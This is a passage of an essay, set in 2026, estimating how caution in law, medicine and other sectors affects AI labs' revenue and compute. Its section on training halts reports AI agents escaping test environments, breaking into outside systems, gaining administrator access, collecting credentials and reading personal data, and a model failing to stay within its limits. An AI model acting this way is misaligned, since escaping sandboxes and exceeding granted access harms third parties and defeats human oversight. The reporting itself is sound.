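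Total spending grew 5.4-fold in a year, which is about 15% a month. At that rate the industry would make up a 12% loss in less than a month. If spending only doubled each year, the recovery would take a little over two months.

The result depends on which spending counts as non-coding. General chatbots account for $25.0 billion of the $43.3 billion, and programmers may use them as much as lawyers do. That leaves at most $18.3 billion for specialised applications in law, medicine and other work. But the calculation omits the roughly $100 billion that businesses spend on AI outside finished applications, much of it probably through APIs. Anthropic found that nearly half of the actions by agents on its API were in software engineering, so the table's last row assumes that half of that $100 billion is for other work.

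| Spending that falls by half | Amount lost | Fall in total | Total compared with a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised applications, $18.3 billion | $9.2 billion | 5% | 5.1 times |
| All non-coding applications, $43.3 billion | $21.7 billion | 12% | 4.7 times |
| Non-coding applications and half of other spending, about $93 billion | $46.5 billion | 26% | 3.9 times |

The largest of these losses equals only about two months of growth at last year's rate. The laboratories would also lose less than the amounts in the table, because specialised vendors keep part of what their customers pay.

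A more serious weakness is that these buyers are already cautious. They spend the $43.3 billion despite their caution, so halving it doesn't measure how much revenue caution costs the laboratories. That depends on how much these buyers would spend if they trusted agents as much as software companies do. If they would then spend five times as much on specialised applications, caution is already keeping about $73 billion a year out of the market, or 41% of the current total. Nobody knows the right multiple. A law firm might spend little more even if it trusted agents completely, because it would still have to pay someone to check the agents' work.

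### While capacity is scarce

An AI lab loses little when some customers hold back if it already has more customers than it can serve. In April 2026 Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

A laboratory that can serve 100 units of demand might have coding customers who want 90 units and other customers who want 40, leaving 30 unserved. If caution cuts the other customers' demand to 20, total demand is still 110 and the laboratory still sells all 100 units. It loses sales only if the other customers want less than 10. In general, its revenue is the price times capacity or total demand, whichever is smaller, so caution reduces revenue only if it pushes total demand below capacity.

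This assumes that coding customers will pay the same price for the capacity that other sectors leave unused. They probably will while demand is strong, since laboratories generally charge the same for a token whether it is used for a contract or for code. McKinsey's survey also contains some evidence of unmet demand. The 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were about three times as likely as the rest to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents. These firms might buy more if prices fell, although selling at a discount would bring in less revenue per unit.

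The argument no longer holds once capacity catches up with demand. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, uses Anthropic's contracts to estimate that Anthropic's computing capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. That is a fifteenfold rise over four or five years, or 72% to 97% a year. Spending on coding grew much faster than that last year, so coding could fill new capacity for a while. But newer chips generate more tokens from the same power, so demand for coding would have to grow even faster than the number of gigawatts to fill the new capacity alone until 2030.

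OpenAI may have reached this point already. Its revenue barely changed in October and November, and if it had spare capacity then, it lost a sale each time a customer held back.

A sudden loss of customers in law or medicine could speed up research for a time. A laboratory that has to pay for chips whether or not customers use them could use the idle ones for experiments to develop its next model. It could continue only while it had money from other customers or from investors.

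### The revenue investors expect

The best argument that caution in other sectors matters is that it could limit future revenue. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which PitchBook (2026) calculated made sense only if the company's annual revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Its revenue run rate at the end of October was $81 billion. In November, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which would proportionally require annual revenue of $540 billion to $700 billion. Understanding AI concluded that Anthropic's compute commitments also depend on sales far above current levels.

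No analyst appears to have published an estimate of how much of this could come from coding alone, but a rough calculation is possible. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $10,300 a year. At that rate, Anthropic would need 34 million developers to earn $345 billion. Common estimates put the number of professional programmers worldwide at around 30 million. Many of them work in countries where $10,300 is a large part of a programmer's salary, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI and others for these customers.

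Programmers could also use far more than this. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. At that rate, Anthropic could earn $345 billion from only 2.3 million people. Coding could therefore supply the revenue investors expect if ordinary companies found such heavy use worthwhile. The spending limits at Uber and elsewhere suggest that most don't yet, so the forecasts probably include a lot of revenue from other professions.

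If that money didn't come, Anthropic would find it harder to pay for new compute. Goldman Sachs expects the company's annual free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, to turn positive only in 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Until then, it may have to rely on its savings or on outside capital. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told CNBC he would like the company to borrow at some point and hopes for an investment-grade credit rating. Anyone deciding on such a rating would want to know whether hospitals, insurers and law firms would become large customers.

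Valuations do respond to disappointing growth. Yeni Şafak reports that expectations of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as quarterly growth slowed and prices fell. It also says the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue wouldn't arrive. The IMF fears this because companies such as Google and Amazon are at once Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers.

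The possible delay can be estimated only with invented revenue shares. Suppose investors expect revenue of $400 billion in 2030, half of it from outside coding, and caution cuts that non-coding revenue in half. Total revenue would then be $300 billion. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At the same ratio, the compute budget would fall from $232 billion to $174 billion, or by a quarter. Having a quarter less compute would set a company back five or six months if its capacity would otherwise grow by 72% to 97% a year.

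That is several times the delay in the first calculation, and a loss of investor confidence could lengthen it. But much of the effect would come late in the decade, because Anthropic has already signed contracts for much of its compute and can't easily cancel most of them. A collapse in expected sales to hospitals might slow Anthropic but hardly affect Google, its largest competitor, which can pay for training out of its advertising profits.

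Spending in these sectors is rising for now, as the plans of insurers and drug companies in McKinsey's survey suggest. Caution would significantly reduce the laboratories' compute only if it lasted for years and investors came to believe it would last.

### What did stop training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's first halt followed a July attack in which its agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the pause lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

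In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

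OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported at the time. OpenAI later said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November.

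Anthropic's first halt also followed unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. A supplier's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection but did, and four of Anthropic's models got into real systems during exercises that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access, collected passwords or similar credentials, and read someone's personal information, according to The Indian Express (2026). Anthropic found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new model to improve its protection against theft.

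| Laboratory | What it stopped | Trigger | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its latest models | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unmet safety criteria | Successor released on 17 November |
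| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Models' access to outside systems | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Initial training of a new model | Concern about theft, with no incident reported | More than a month |

None of these accounts mentions a customer asking for a halt or threatening to leave. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some of these organisations may have been customers, but the report doesn't indicate that they influenced the pause.

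Customers could still have had an indirect effect. Banks and hospitals fear models that go beyond their instructions, and OpenAI may have judged that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would cost it business. That would fit the view that commercial pressure makes AI more controllable. There is no public evidence that OpenAI reasoned this way, though a company might not say so if it had.

Where customers' influence is visible, it mostly favoured fewer restrictions. In early September Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos model families in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and models that refused legitimate requests too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same week OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers because the model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.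 Anthropic's customers complained that safeguards got in their way, though reducing mistaken refusals needn't make a model less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it needs to release more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can cause delays.

The halts were also short compared with the pace of progress. METR estimates that time horizons double every 129 days, so OpenAI's 11-day pause lasted less than a tenth of the doubling time. Progress may not have stopped even for that long, because researchers could still analyse earlier results and plan new experiments.

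### The delays announced in November

Anthropic won't begin pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it was a precaution, not a response to a security incident. It isn't clear whether this extends the delay described in the prospectus or concerns another model.

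Amodei also announced a trial rule on automating AI research. Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. He calls this a small first step towards a speed limit. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its researchers would be without the newest one for this work about 12% of the time, but they could still use the previous one.

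OpenAI has resumed training and releases. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards for more powerful models, but OpenAI hasn't committed to another pause. Both companies have acknowledged that they could lose ground to competitors if they slow down.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills the company may hold back "even when it costs us", but several employees feared that executives would put profit first. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who may be more worried than their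 colleagues.

If AI companies kept models in-house, customers' caution would have less effect on AI research. Anthropic already uses an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In August it had no plans to release the model. A hospital's refusal to use such a model can't slow the research Anthropic does with it. But an unreleased model brings in no sales, so the company would have to pay for its most advanced work with revenue from older models and would depend more on other sectors' business.
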